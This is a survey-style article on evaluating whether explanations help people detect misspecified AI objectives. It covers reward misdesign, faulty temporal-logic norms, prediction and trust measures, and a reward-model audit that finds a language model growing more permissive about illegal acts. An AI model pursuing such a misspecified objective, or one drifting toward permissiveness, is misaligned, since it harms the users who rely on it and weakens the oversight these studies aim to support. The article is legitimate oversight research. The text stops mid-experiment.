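# Measuring whether explanations help people detect misspecified objectives

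## Misspecified objectives, explanations and what it means to detect an error

An AI system has a misspecified objective when the goal it pursues differs from the one its designers or users want. The error may be in a formula that scores the system's behaviour, a goal the system learned from examples, or a written rule that permits something it should forbid. Such errors can go unnoticed for a long time, because a system with the wrong goal may behave well in every situation that anyone has observed. Many researchers hope that explanations will help people detect them. An explanation, broadly, is any information that accompanies a system's behaviour and shows what the system is pursuing or why it acted as it did. Experiments can test whether people find more misspecified objectives when they have this information, but the size of the reported benefit depends heavily on how the experimenters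 measure it.

### Reward functions and norms

Reward functions belong to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial which actions earn it the most points. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give the usual definition: the function takes a state of the world, an action and the state that follows, and returns a number. The sum of these numbers over a whole run, or trajectory, is the return:

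$$G(\tau)=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The reward function in effect ranks trajectories, and it is wrong when its ranking differs from how the people whose interests are at stake would rank them.

Lavaland, a toy world from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), shows how such an error can go unnoticed. A robot crosses a grid towards a target, and its designer wants it to keep off the grass. Its reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights of, say, 10 for reaching the target, −1 for each square of grass and 0 for dirt. The designer tests this reward only on maps without lava and never thinks about lava, so its weight is also 0. On a map with lava, the robot drives straight through it. Watching more lava-free runs cannot reveal the error, because on those maps the robot behaves exactly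 as it would under the reward she meant to write.

Real reward functions contain errors at least as bad. Knox and colleagues took published rewards for self-driving cars and compared a trip in which the car stays parked with one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway. They could calculate both returns for nine publications, and in seven of them the crash scored higher. These faults are natural, meaning that they arose in ordinary design rather than being planted for a study. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained car behaved to their satisfaction. That procedure should remove errors that show up in the behaviour the designers look at, but it does much less to remove other errors.

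A norm states what an agent must or must not do. One way to write norms precisely is in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U). *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019) describes an agent that plans under norms written this way and lets its user change them in plain English. The system translates phrases such as "leave the store while holding something" into formulas with a single "always" or "eventually" operator.

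Suppose that someone wants a shopping robot never to carry off unpaid goods, and writes

$$\neg\,\text{leave}\;\,U\;\,\text{pay}$$

which means that the robot does not leave until it has paid. As long as it buys one thing per trip, its conduct is faultless. If it picks up two things and pays for one, the first payment satisfies the rule and the robot may walk out with the other item. The intended rule was an "always" rule: at no time does the robot leave while it holds something unpaid. (The short formula has a further defect. On the standard reading, "until" also requires that the payment happen at some point, so a robot that finds nothing to buy cannot leave without a violation.) A check that the robot obeys its rule would find nothing wrong, because it does obey. What has failed is validation, the judgement whether a specification captures what its author intended.

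Bad behaviour can have other causes. In one version of the lava story, the robot's terrain recogniser was trained only on grass and dirt, so its output on lava is meaningless. That fault lies as much in perception as in the reward. Experiments on explanations have used faults in rewards, norms, an agent's perception and classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories). A result about one of these may not hold for another.

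### What people may see

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) sorts explanations of rewards into those that describe features and weights and those that show behaviour. Feature explanations may list all the weights, list only the most important ones, or merge several features into one familiar concept. Behaviour explanations may show the best and worst trajectories according to the agent's reward function, or a summary made of selected moments. These moments are often the states in which the best and worst available actions differ most in expected future reward. Behaviour explanations also include reward decomposition, which splits the expected reward of an action into components. A viewer can then see, for instance, that a turn scores well on progress and badly on grass.

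Other explanations answer questions. A counterfactual describes what the agent would have done, or what would have followed, if something had been different. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, built an agent that answers "why" questions in ordinary sentences by comparing what it did with other trajectories and the rules each would have broken. The simplest explanation for such an agent is the rule itself, as a formula or in English. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, add saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced an action, and decision trees that approximate the agent's whole policy.

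These explanations differ greatly in how much they could reveal about the lava. The complete list of weights shows a 0 beside lava if lava is listed, but the reader has to think to look for it. A list of only the largest weights omits lava. A summary of runs on lava-free maps shows the robot driving well and might even reassure someone who had doubts.

### Five things a study may ask for

"Detecting an error" can mean noticing that something is wrong, picking the faulty system out of several, naming the fault, correcting it, or declining to rely on the system. People who succeed at one of these may fail at another.

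When several faults produce the same symptom, a person can notice a problem without being able to name its cause. Rachum and colleagues list candidate faults for a small grid world where a large treasure is worth 10 points and a small one 1. An agent may settle for small treasures because a penalty makes hovering near them more rewarding, because a parameter makes it discount distant rewards too steeply, or because somebody has cut the large treasure's value to 1.5. A person who sees the agent loitering has noticed a problem but still has to work out which fault caused it. Picking the faulty system is easier because participants know that a fault exists, which nobody tells the user of a real product, and because someone guessing between two systems is right half the time.

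People can also correct a fault that they could not describe. Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark in which they score only how well the repaired agent performs and never ask for the cause of the fault. A person who does not know what is wrong with a system may still sensibly refuse to rely on it. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report from a research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) distinguish reliance, which is behaviour that an observer can record, from trust, which people mostly report about themselves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly distinguishes monitoring a system from intervening in it. It treats the power and the means to stop or override a system as separate requirements, in addition to awareness of a problem.

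### Hits, false alarms and the benefit of an explanation

When people judge systems one at a time, each judgment has one of four outcomes. Rejecting a faulty system is a hit, and accepting it is a miss. Rejecting a sound system is a false alarm, and accepting it is called a correct rejection because the person correctly rejects the idea that there is a fault. The hit rate is the share of faulty systems that people judge faulty, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound systems that they judge faulty.

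The vocabulary comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it for people who check the outputs of AI. Its use is to separate sensitivity, how well someone can tell faulty from sound, from response bias, how readily that person reports a fault. In the standard model

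$$d' = z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

where *H* is the hit rate, *F* the false-alarm rate, and *z* turns a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. Sensitivity is *d′*. The criterion *c* falls as people become readier to reject.

A hypothetical example shows why both rates matter. Without an explanation, people reject 80% of faulty robots and 10% of sound ones. With an explanation, they reject 90% of faulty robots and 20% of sound ones. A study that included only faulty robots would show a gain of ten percentage points. But *d′* is 2.12 in both conditions, and only *c* changes, from 0.22 to −0.22. People reject more robots of both kinds but are no better at telling them apart. If half of all robots are faulty, overall accuracy stays at 85%. If the base rate of faulty robots is one in ten, accuracy falls from 89% to 81%.

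*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift of this sort, although its judges were five language models and the errors were in restaurant recommendations. Each judge saw a recommendation, the customer reviews needed to check it, and anything from no account of the checking to an elaborate step-by-step report. The judges rejected over 99% of the bad recommendations with every type of account, and in 98% of those cases they correctly named the violated requirement. More elaborate accounts mainly led the judges to reject more good recommendations. The rate of these false alarms rose from 58% to 96% in the most susceptible model but barely changed in the two strongest. People might well err in the other direction and accept too much when an explanation looks thorough, and a hit rate alone would not show which had happened.

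The benefit of an explanation, then, is performance with it minus performance without it, on the task that it is supposed to help with (the target task). Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, put this formally. They specify the possible states of the world, the actions open to a person and a score for each combination, and define the behavioural value of an explanation as

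$$\Delta = B - B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}$$

the expected score of people who have it, less the expected score of people who have everything else but not the explanation. For a misspecified objective the state is "wrong" or "right", the action is to reject or accept, and the score can make a miss cost more than a false alarm, as one would want for a self-driving car.

The value of an explanation can be negative. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged the sentiment of beer reviews with an AI's help, and found that one type of explanation lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. In another experiment, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised their accuracy by ten points, but highlighting random words raised it by seven. So even a proper no-explanation control group, with the same task and the same information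 apart from the explanation, leaves some doubt about whether the explanation's content caused the improvement. Stumpf and colleagues warn against an even weaker test, comparing scores before and after people improve a model, since people may improve it without any explanation.

Guo and colleagues also prove that a perfectly rational person who already has a model's inputs and prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed only from these. Such explanations can only help imperfect readers use information they already have. An explanation of an objective can inform even a perfectly rational reader, because a list of reward weights may include information about lava that the reader couldn't get from runs without lava.

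### Three levels of evaluation

Much of the debate about how to test explanations goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which argued that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. One of its cases was "mismatched objectives". For example, a clinical system might optimise cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. An explanation could reveal that gap, and the paper distinguished three levels of evaluation for testing whether it does.

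Application-grounded evaluation has real people do real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses, and tests whether they do the job better, for example by identifying more errors. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task. Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to change. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores a formal property of the explanation, such as how few features it uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this last kind most suitable once studies with people had shown that the property matters.

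"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" reserves the word "proxy" for evaluation without human participants. The term now covers any easier task that stands in for the target task, including prediction by human participants. The paper says that a claim should match the evaluation behind it, and lists as an open problem which simplified tasks keep what is essential in the real one. A researcher who says that a method helps people find wrong objectives, on the evidence that it helps them predict the next action, is assuming an answer to that problem.

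Most papers on explainable AI do not test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large bibliographic database and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human testing, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their method on people. This figure is probably too low, because the search terms included "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not the very common "user study", and the search left out workshop papers. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. Smaller surveys they cite found human tests in about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences, and in 8 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning. The true share is uncertain, but papers with human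 tests are a minority on all of these counts.

A study with participants may still not be a useful test. Suh and colleagues found that in many of the 128 papers, researchers asked participants little more than whether they thought the output was explainable, and 13 papers did not report how many people took part. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, similarly criticise researchers in their own field who do test people but tend to collect opinions. They ask for measures of behaviour that fit the purpose of the explanation, and they separate debugging an agent, which includes searching for a misspecified objective, from working alongside it.

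An experimenter who wants to know whether a list of reward weights helps people catch the lava error has to choose a task, a measure, a source of error and participants. She can ask people to predict the robot's next move, judge whether its reward is right, or correct the reward. She can measure their opinion of the list, how often they detect real errors (with or without counting false alarms), or how well their confidence matches their accuracy. She can create the error herself by deleting a lava penalty, so that the right answer is known, or collect rewards that engineers got wrong by accident. The choice of participants matters because people recruited online for twenty minutes may read a list of weights quite differently from an engineer who has written one.

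## Prediction and multiple-choice tests of understanding

A simple way to test an explanation is to see whether people who have it can predict what the system will do. Such a test has right answers, almost anyone can take it, and a computer can mark it. But it is still a proxy task, because people rarely need to predict a robot's next move for its own sake, and someone who predicts well may not notice that the robot has the wrong goal.

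### The same explanations in two tasks

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both a prediction task and the decision task it was meant to stand in for. Both used 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI decided whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either inductive or deductive. Inductive explanations showed four other plates that the AI counted as similar, and the reader had to work out what they had in common. Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Either kind could reveal an error. For example, one list included avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

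In the prediction task, 183 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, saw each plate with its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. Everyone saw 12 plates with each of the two explanation styles. They were correct 64% of the time with either style, and about 40% of the time when the explanation contained a mistake. They found the inductive style less demanding, and 62% said they would rather use the inductive AI to judge real plates.

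In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. The 18 who had no AI were right 46% of the time, no better than chance. The 19 who saw only the AI's recommendations were right 68% of the time, and the 65 who also saw explanations (each person saw both styles) were right 74% of the time. The two styles again did about equally well overall. When the recommendation was wrong, however, people answered correctly 63% of the time with inductive explanations and 48% with deductive ones. When the recommendation was right, the figures were 78% and 81%, which is not a significant difference. Because three quarters of the recommendations were right, the overall average obscured the difference between the styles on the wrong ones.

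Preferences also reversed in the decision task, where 63% of participants preferred the deductive AI and 65% trusted it more. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

On average, participants rejected wrong recommendations (hits) 63% of the time with inductive explanations and 48% with deductive ones, and rejected right recommendations (false alarms) 22% and 19% of the time. These rates give a sensitivity *d′* of about 1.10 for the inductive style and 0.83 for the deductive, with a criterion *c* of 0.22 and 0.46 respectively. The inductive examples seem to have made people better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and also more willing to reject both. These figures are rough because each participant saw only three wrong recommendations per style.

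Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to attention. People have to read an explanation to predict an AI's answer from it, but someone judging a plate can just glance at the recommendation. A third study gave this some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in a laboratory while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the inductive explanations and ten found them easier, which matches the online results for the prediction task better than those for the decision task. Thinking aloud may plausibly have made them read as carefully as the prediction task requires, but they differed from the Mechanical Turk workers in other ways too. The laboratory participants also tended to follow wrong recommendations more when the explanation was inductive, the opposite of the online result.

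The finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The two explanation styles led to similar prediction scores and similar overall accuracy in the decision task. The prediction scores did not reflect the difference on wrong recommendations, which is the difference that matters for detecting errors. The predictors' preferences would have been a good guide, since they favoured the style that exposed more errors, but the people making decisions favoured the other one. Buçinca and colleagues also give no separate figure for how people without explanations did on wrong recommendations, so it is unclear whether either style was better than no explanation in those cases. The fault was also in a classifier, and people can't check a reward function the way they can check a claim about one plate, by looking at it.

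### Five measures for debugging an agent

Gyevnar and Towers propose five measures for testing whether explanations help people debug a trained agent. They illustrate each measure with a small grid game in which a soldier protects a villager from skeletons, but they ran no experiment using the measures.

The most familiar test is next-action prediction. Participants see a situation and an explanation, then pick the agent's next move, its next several moves, or the move it would rate worst. Gyevnar and Towers point out that the answer may be easy to guess, and that one move reveals little about an agent that makes thousands. A more serious problem for detecting wrong objectives is that different objectives can produce the same move. In Gyevnar and Towers's example, the soldier moves north, towards a skeleton that threatens the villager. A soldier rewarded only for killing skeletons might well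 do the same, so participants could predict the move without knowing which soldier they were watching.

Goal prediction is much closer to the target task. Researchers train several agents on different reward functions, describe each goal in words, and ask participants which goal a given agent has. The options for the soldier might be to protect the villager, only to kill skeletons, or to die as soon as possible. People would soon be able to tell the last of these from the first. Gyevnar and Towers want the reward functions not to overlap, which makes the answers easy to mark but leaves out the errors that are hardest to spot, such as the faulty reward in Lavaland, which overlaps with the intended one on every map without lava.

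Sub-goals, such as crossing the nearest bridge, fall between the next move and the final goal. Researchers have no agreed way to establish an agent's true sub-goal, so they may have to label situations by hand with whatever reading of the behaviour seems reasonable. These labels can hide an error in the objective. If the researchers believe that the soldier is on its way to protect the villager, they will record that as the right answer, and a participant who correctly suspects that it is only after skeletons will be marked wrong.

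The counterfactual measure asks participants what change to the situation would make the agent act differently. Of the five measures, it is the best suited to misspecified objectives, because a well-chosen change separates goals that otherwise look alike. Removing the villager, for example, would take away a bodyguard's reason to go north but not a skeleton-hunter's. However, someone has to think of that change, and a list of options that only move grass and dirt around won't reveal the missing lava penalty.

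Gyevnar and Towers would also record response times as a rough sign of mental effort, a measure they call easy to collect but very noisy. Response time has no particular connection to whether a goal is right. A smooth explanation of a badly designed robot could well produce faster answers than one that makes people stop and think, as they should when looking for errors.

### Testing whether people know the reward

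Some researchers have tested people's knowledge of the reward itself. Sanneman and Shah proposed four measures, in which people describe the reward freely, pick the relevant features from a longer list, say which behaviour the reward favours, or demonstrate the best behaviour under it. These could give very different results for the lava robot. A person may demonstrate the best route on a lava-free map without ever thinking about lava. Seeing lava on a list of features would at least prompt them to consider it. Free description is the strictest measure, because the person has to think of lava unprompted.

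Later work suggests that such measures capture different things. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) tested four measures of how well a person's reward function matches an agent's, then used factor analysis to look for a smaller number of quantities underlying the scores. The analysis found two. Feature alignment is how similar the person's features and weights are to the agent's, and policy alignment is how similar their choices of behaviour are. Prediction tests presumably measure mostly policy alignment, but a missing lava penalty is an error in the features and weights. Two people who agree on every lava-free route may still disagree about that penalty.

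In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah also compared many kinds of reward explanation in experiments with people. Stating the reward directly worked well whether the reward had few features or many, though people understood the reward less well and had a higher workload when it had more features. Abstraction, the merging of features, was the next best approach and reduced the workload when the reward was complex.

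Both results need care when applied to wrong objectives. A list of weights contains the answers to questions about weights, so people's success with it partly reflects their ability to read a list. An abstraction that merges lava, grass and dirt into "terrain" would reduce the reader's work by removing the line that exposes the error. Sanneman stresses that the abstraction has to suit the domain, the context and the user.

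Participants can understand a reward function without recognizing that it is misspecified. For example, a participant who correctly reports that lava has a weight of 0 may see nothing wrong with that weight. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) addresses whether a reward function accurately encodes a human stakeholder's preferences. An experiment on detecting misspecified objectives needs participants to compare the reward function with those preferences, which a comprehension test does not require.

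### Naming what a Pacman agent is after

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, came closer to the target task by changing the reward functions of agents that play Pacman and testing whether people could tell what each agent was trying to achieve. One agent had the game's normal reward, which gives the most points for eating ghosts while they are blue. Another got points only for eating power pills, and a third got a point for every step it survived. In earlier work, Olson and colleagues had compared a normal agent with one that could not see an object on the screen. Altered rewards make the test harder because participants cannot simply look for something that the agent ignores.

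The explanations were counterfactual images. Participants saw a scene from the game beside an altered version in which the agent would supposedly have moved differently, and could fade between the two with a slider. For example, if the agent takes a detour in the original scene but the short way when a ghost is removed, it was probably avoiding the ghost. Huber and colleagues compared their own method of generating these images with an older one and with a control group that saw only the original scenes.

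For each agent, participants saw five scenes and chose up to two of six objects as most important to its strategy. They scored a point if they picked the right object and no wrong one (picking Pacman itself did not count against them). Out of three points, the control group averaged 0.8, the group with the older method 1.18 and the group with the new method 1.65. Picking one object other than Pacman at random would average 0.6, so the control group learned very little from the scenes alone.

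The new method doubled the control group's score, but two details of the experiment complicate this large gain. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people per group and excluded, among others, those who never looked at a counterfactual image, a rule that could not exclude anyone in the control group. The control group kept all 30 members and the new method's group kept 23, so the exclusions may have removed careless people from only one group. This cannot explain the whole difference in averages, because the new method's group would still have averaged about 1.27 if all seven missing people had scored zero. The images were also often wrong. When Huber and colleagues fed them back to the Pacman agents, the new method's images produced the stated move in only 46% to 59% of cases, and the older method's in 20% to 28%. People may have learned less from the counterfactual itself than from noticing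 which objects the image had changed, which would nearly reveal the answer in a test about which object matters.

Participants also chose which agent in a pair should play for them to score more points, and which to survive longer. Here the explanations no longer made a significant difference. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice requires knowledge of Pacman as well as of the agent. They say people often assume that an agent that survives longer will also score more, when an aggressive one can earn more from blue ghosts. This task was the part of the study most like judging an objective, because participants had to compare what an agent pursues with what they wanted from it.

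Other explanations have had mixed results on similar tests. Huber and colleagues cite an earlier study in which saliency maps did not improve people's understanding of agents' strategies, and another in which participants who saw reward decompositions got 60% of the possible points. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports an experiment with 124 non-experts and an agent in a simple strategy game. Saliency maps and bars showing the predicted components of reward significantly improved people's mental models when shown together, but neither did so alone. It is a little surprising that the reward bars were not enough on their own, since they are more direct evidence about an objective.

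### Choosing a language model's objective from a list

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a separate program that scores answers, and nobody may know exactly what it rewards. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a system that tries to find out. It takes copies of the language model from successive stages of training and has another model propose short descriptions of what is changing, such as "increase response length and verbosity". It then keeps the descriptions that best account for the reward scores. To illustrate an objective, it selects prompts for which the successive copies' answers follow the overall trend, and tries to cover varied subjects.

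Twenty Mechanical Turk workers took a multiple-choice test of whether Obj-Disco's examples help people identify the correct objective. In each trial, a worker saw four prompts, the model's successive answers to each one during training, and four possible objectives, one of which was correct. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, had seen the same answers and written the other three objectives, which it was told to make plausible but incorrect. The workers made 400 judgments, half with Obj-Disco's examples and half with randomly drawn ones. They chose the correct objective 39.9% of the time with Obj-Disco's examples and 25.5% of the time with random ones, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

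So the examples helped, but people still chose wrongly in three trials out of five. If every participant either knew the answer or guessed blindly, 39.9% correct would mean that they knew it about 20% of the time:

$$\frac{0.399-0.25}{1-0.25}\approx 0.20$$

The statistical test also assumes the judgments are independent, although only 20 people made them, so the result is probably less certain than it looks.

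The result for random examples suggests that people learn nothing from a handful of ordinary outputs about which objective is driving the change, though the wrong options may have made this comparison harsher than necessary. GPT-4o-mini wrote the wrong options to suit the answers shown, so with random examples a wrong option might describe those four prompts better than the correct one did. Obj-Disco, by contrast, had picked its examples because they fit the correct option.

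The workers also did not have to say whether an objective was bad. In a separate case study, Chen and colleagues trained a model with a reward for helpfulness and ran Obj-Disco on it 34 times. In 58.8% of the runs, Obj-Disco found an objective that a language model judged to be misaligned, such as greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts. No one has tested whether people would have picked out the permissive trend from the examples and objected to it.

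### How scores come out too high

In several of these tests, a good explanation may contain the answer. Gyevnar and Towers note that a counterfactual explanation often states the exact change participants must identify in the counterfactual measure, so they only have to copy it. For the same reason, a next-action test has to exclude explanations that mention the next action, and a goal test has to exclude those that give the full goal. But a plain statement of the goal may be the most useful explanation for someone checking whether the goal is wrong. Researchers then have to either exclude it or run a test that only measures reading. It is better to ask participants to judge whether the goal is wrong, because even a complete list of reward weights does not include the judgment that one of them is wrong.

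Multiple-choice tests also give participants ideas that an auditor would have to come up with alone, and correcting for guessing does not fix this. The hardest part of auditing a model is thinking of the possibility that, for example, it may be growing more permissive about crime, but a participant can read that idea as one of four options. The Pacman players likewise chose from six objects. Listed options can also lower scores if the wrong ones are convincing, as may have happened with the random examples in the Obj-Disco test. Whether the list raises or lowers scores, and by how much, therefore depends on who wrote it.

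Overlap between the agent's actual and intended behavior also inflates scores on prediction tests. Let *q* be the share of test situations in which the agent does what it would do under the intended objective. A participant who assumes the objective is right, and knows how such an agent would behave, scores *q*. If the lava robot's route differs from the intended one on 2 maps out of 40, a person who has missed the fault completely can score 95%. An explanation that raises the average score from 70% to 90% may do so entirely through better predictions on the other 38 maps, by teaching people how the robot gets round corners.

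Gyevnar and Towers recommend a no-explanation group in any such study. They suggest that in some cases this group should get a plain description of the agent's next action, to see what people can do with that information alone. Either version would show whether people score well without the explanation, but not whether the score has anything to do with the objective. That depends on which situations the researcher puts in the test.

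### What an explanation is worth for a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman's decision theory gives a more general reason for the gap between predicting and detecting. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a summary of their paper, Jessica Hullman complains that many studies of explanations measure "upstream" outcomes, such as whether people understand an explanation or find it intuitive, without identifying the decision it should improve. She recommends two calculations before any experiment, each of which gives an upper limit on what an explanation could achieve.

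The theoretic value of a task is the gain in expected score when a perfectly rational person goes from knowing only the general odds to having all the available information about each case. Suppose one robot in ten has a faulty reward, accepting a faulty robot loses 5 points, and rejecting a sound one loses 1 point. Someone who knows only this should accept every robot, losing an average of 0.5 points per robot. Information about individual robots can therefore raise the average score by at most 0.5 points. If a task's theoretic value is low, an experiment on it will reveal little about explanations, however good they are.

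The potential complementary value takes account of what people can already do. Suppose that, unaided, they reject 80% of the faulty robots and 10% of the sound ones. Their average cost is then 0.19:

$$0.1\times0.2\times5+0.9\times0.1\times1=0.19$$

An explanation can improve people's performance only up to certain limits. Once the experimenters know these limits, they can run the experiment and compare the observed improvement with the largest possible one. A small effect may mean that the explanation was poor or that the task left little room for improvement.

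The same reasoning separates prediction from detection. In a prediction task the unknown is the agent's next move, and in the target task it is whether the reward is wrong. An explanation can be informative about one and worthless for the other. A film of lava-free runs leaves a rational viewer's estimate unchanged,

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{film})=P(\text{wrong})=0.1$$

and the best decision is still to accept. The film's value for that decision is zero, even if people who have watched it predict the robot's lava-free routes very well.

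This framework needs a score for every outcome, and somebody has to know the right score. One of Hullman's readers imagined an AI counsellor that accurately advises a student against studying physics because she would probably regret it. The reason is that the department mistreats women, and some students who hear this might enrol out of indignation. By the counsellor's measure, the explanation has made their decisions worse, but the students may have reasons that the measure leaves out. Hullman agrees that a fuller account should cover cases in which the decision problem itself is misspecified. An experimenter who has planted a wrong reward can ignore this problem because she knows which robots to reject, but people may disagree about which to reject when the reward function is a real one.

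### The case for cheap tests

Researchers still have good reasons to use proxy tasks. Buçinca and colleagues concede that experiments with realistic tasks take a lot of time and money and could slow the field down, and they call for cheaper tests that predict the results of realistic ones. One team wrote on AIhub that the fraud analysts who tested its explanations had to take time out of their daily work. For its next project, on matching conference papers with reviewers, the team began with proxy tasks and stand-in participants. Prediction tests also have an advantage over opinion surveys, because an answer is right or wrong regardless of how the participant feels about the explanation.

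Cheap tests are usually justified as a way to screen out weak methods before running an expensive study. This works if methods that fail the cheap test would also fail the target task, which often seems likely. For example, images that leave people unable to tell whether an agent cares about ghosts or pills are unlikely to help them find a subtler error in its reward. But the assumption can be wrong. A list of weights with a 0 beside lava may not help people predict how a robot will move between patches of grass, because it is hard to work out the route in one's head. Yet that list may be the only available explanation that exposes the fault, and a laboratory that kept only methods with high prediction scores would discard it.

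Screening would be safer if researchers deliberately included some test situations where the intended and actual objectives lead to different behaviour, and reported the scores on those separately. They can do this whenever they have planted the fault themselves, and it takes almost no extra effort. In the nutrition experiments, Buçinca and colleagues separated wrong recommendations from right ones and found a difference of 15 percentage points that the overall average had hidden.

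## Ratings of trust and measures of calibration

Researchers can ask people how much they trust a system and whether they feel they understand it, instead of testing them. The questions take a minute or two and suit almost any system. But they have no right answers, so a high rating can look like a good result whether or not the system deserves trust. When a system has the wrong objective, an explanation that makes people trust it more does harm.

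### What the scales ask

Most ratings use Likert items, which are statements that people agree or disagree with on a scale of five or seven points. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) offers two sets of Likert items for research on explanations. Seven items measure satisfaction, including whether an explanation seems complete, has enough detail and tells people how the tool works. Eight items measure trust, including whether the tool is predictable, works quickly and outperforms a novice. One trust item includes the words "I can count on it to be correct all the time". Agreeing with another, "I am wary of the tool", indicates less trust, so researchers reverse its score before combining the answers.

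None of the fifteen trust items is about whether the tool is pursuing the right goal, so someone who had watched the lava robot only on lava-free maps could reasonably rate it highly on nearly all of them.

Hoffman and colleagues themselves warn that people may feel satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is patchy or wrong. People tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated systems, and asking them to explain one in their own words can correct this. Hoffman and colleagues also suggest asking whether people can imagine circumstances in which the system would make bad decisions. That question might well do more than all fifteen items to help people notice the lava robot's misspecified objective, because it prompts them to think about terrain they have not seen.

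They also point out that mistrust can be justified, and that someone may reasonably trust a system for one job and not for another. A good explanation should therefore lower trust in faulty systems and leave trust in sound ones unchanged or higher. To test for this, a researcher needs ratings of both kinds of system, with and without the explanation. If *T* is mean trust, the explanation's effect on people's ability to tell the systems apart is

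$$(T_{\text{sound}}-T_{\text{faulty}})_{\text{with}}-(T_{\text{sound}}-T_{\text{faulty}})_{\text{without}}$$

A positive number means that the explanation has widened the gap. Few studies collect all four averages.

### A robot that obeys its rules

Kasenberg and colleagues used ratings to evaluate an agent that justifies its decisions with temporal-logic rules. In their scenario, a user wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one. It could get both by stealing, but its rule against stealing outranks its rule about bringing things home, so it buys only the glasses.

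Ninety Mechanical Turk workers, 89 of whom provided usable data, read five short dialogues in which someone questions the robot afterwards. One group read the system's real answers in ordinary English. A second group read the same content with the formulas barely translated, such as "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing". A third group read vague replies, which the researchers wrote by hand, saying that the alternative would have broken more important rules. After each dialogue, participants rated three statements on a five-point scale: that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, that they understood how it makes decisions, and that they trusted its "ability to obey norms in a principled way".

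The answers in ordinary English scored significantly higher than both alternatives on the first two statements. On trust, they scored significantly higher than the barely translated formulas (*p* = 0.004), but their advantage over the vague replies narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.060), although Kasenberg and colleagues count their hypothesis about trust as confirmed. The ordinary English and the barely translated formulas contained the same information about the robot's rules, so the difference in trust between them came from the wording.

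No participant in the experiment rated a robot with a deliberately wrong rule, and none rated the robot without being given an explanation. The trust item also measures whether people think the robot obeys its norms, not whether they think those norms are correct. A participant could correctly and strongly agree that the shopping robot with the faulty "until" rule obeys norms in a principled way without noticing that the norm is wrong.

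The scenario includes a rule that would have made a good test. The robot states that it "must leave the store while holding everything". In a shop that sells only glasses and a watch, this is what the user wants, but in a supermarket the robot would try to buy the entire stock. The rule is stated in plain English, so readers could see the problem, and it would be useful to know how many did. Participants could also have tried to correct the rule, since the system in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* lets a user hypothetically add or remove a norm to see what would change.

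### Higher trust in agents that fail

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) combined ratings with a task that had right answers. The agents made coffee from strange recipes in a grid world based on Minecraft. The researchers kept the kitchen the same throughout training so that the agents would be brittle and fail once someone removed an object, moved it or blocked the way to it.

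An agent's world model predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. Singh and colleagues added a reverse world model, which starts from the result the user wanted and generates an image of the scene in which the agent would have taken the right action. They recruited 70 people through Prolific, an online panel. The 33 people in the control group watched a video of each of four failures and saw four snapshots from it. The other 37 also saw, beside each snapshot, an image of what the agent had expected. Everyone then chose one of four objects and one of four phrases describing what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

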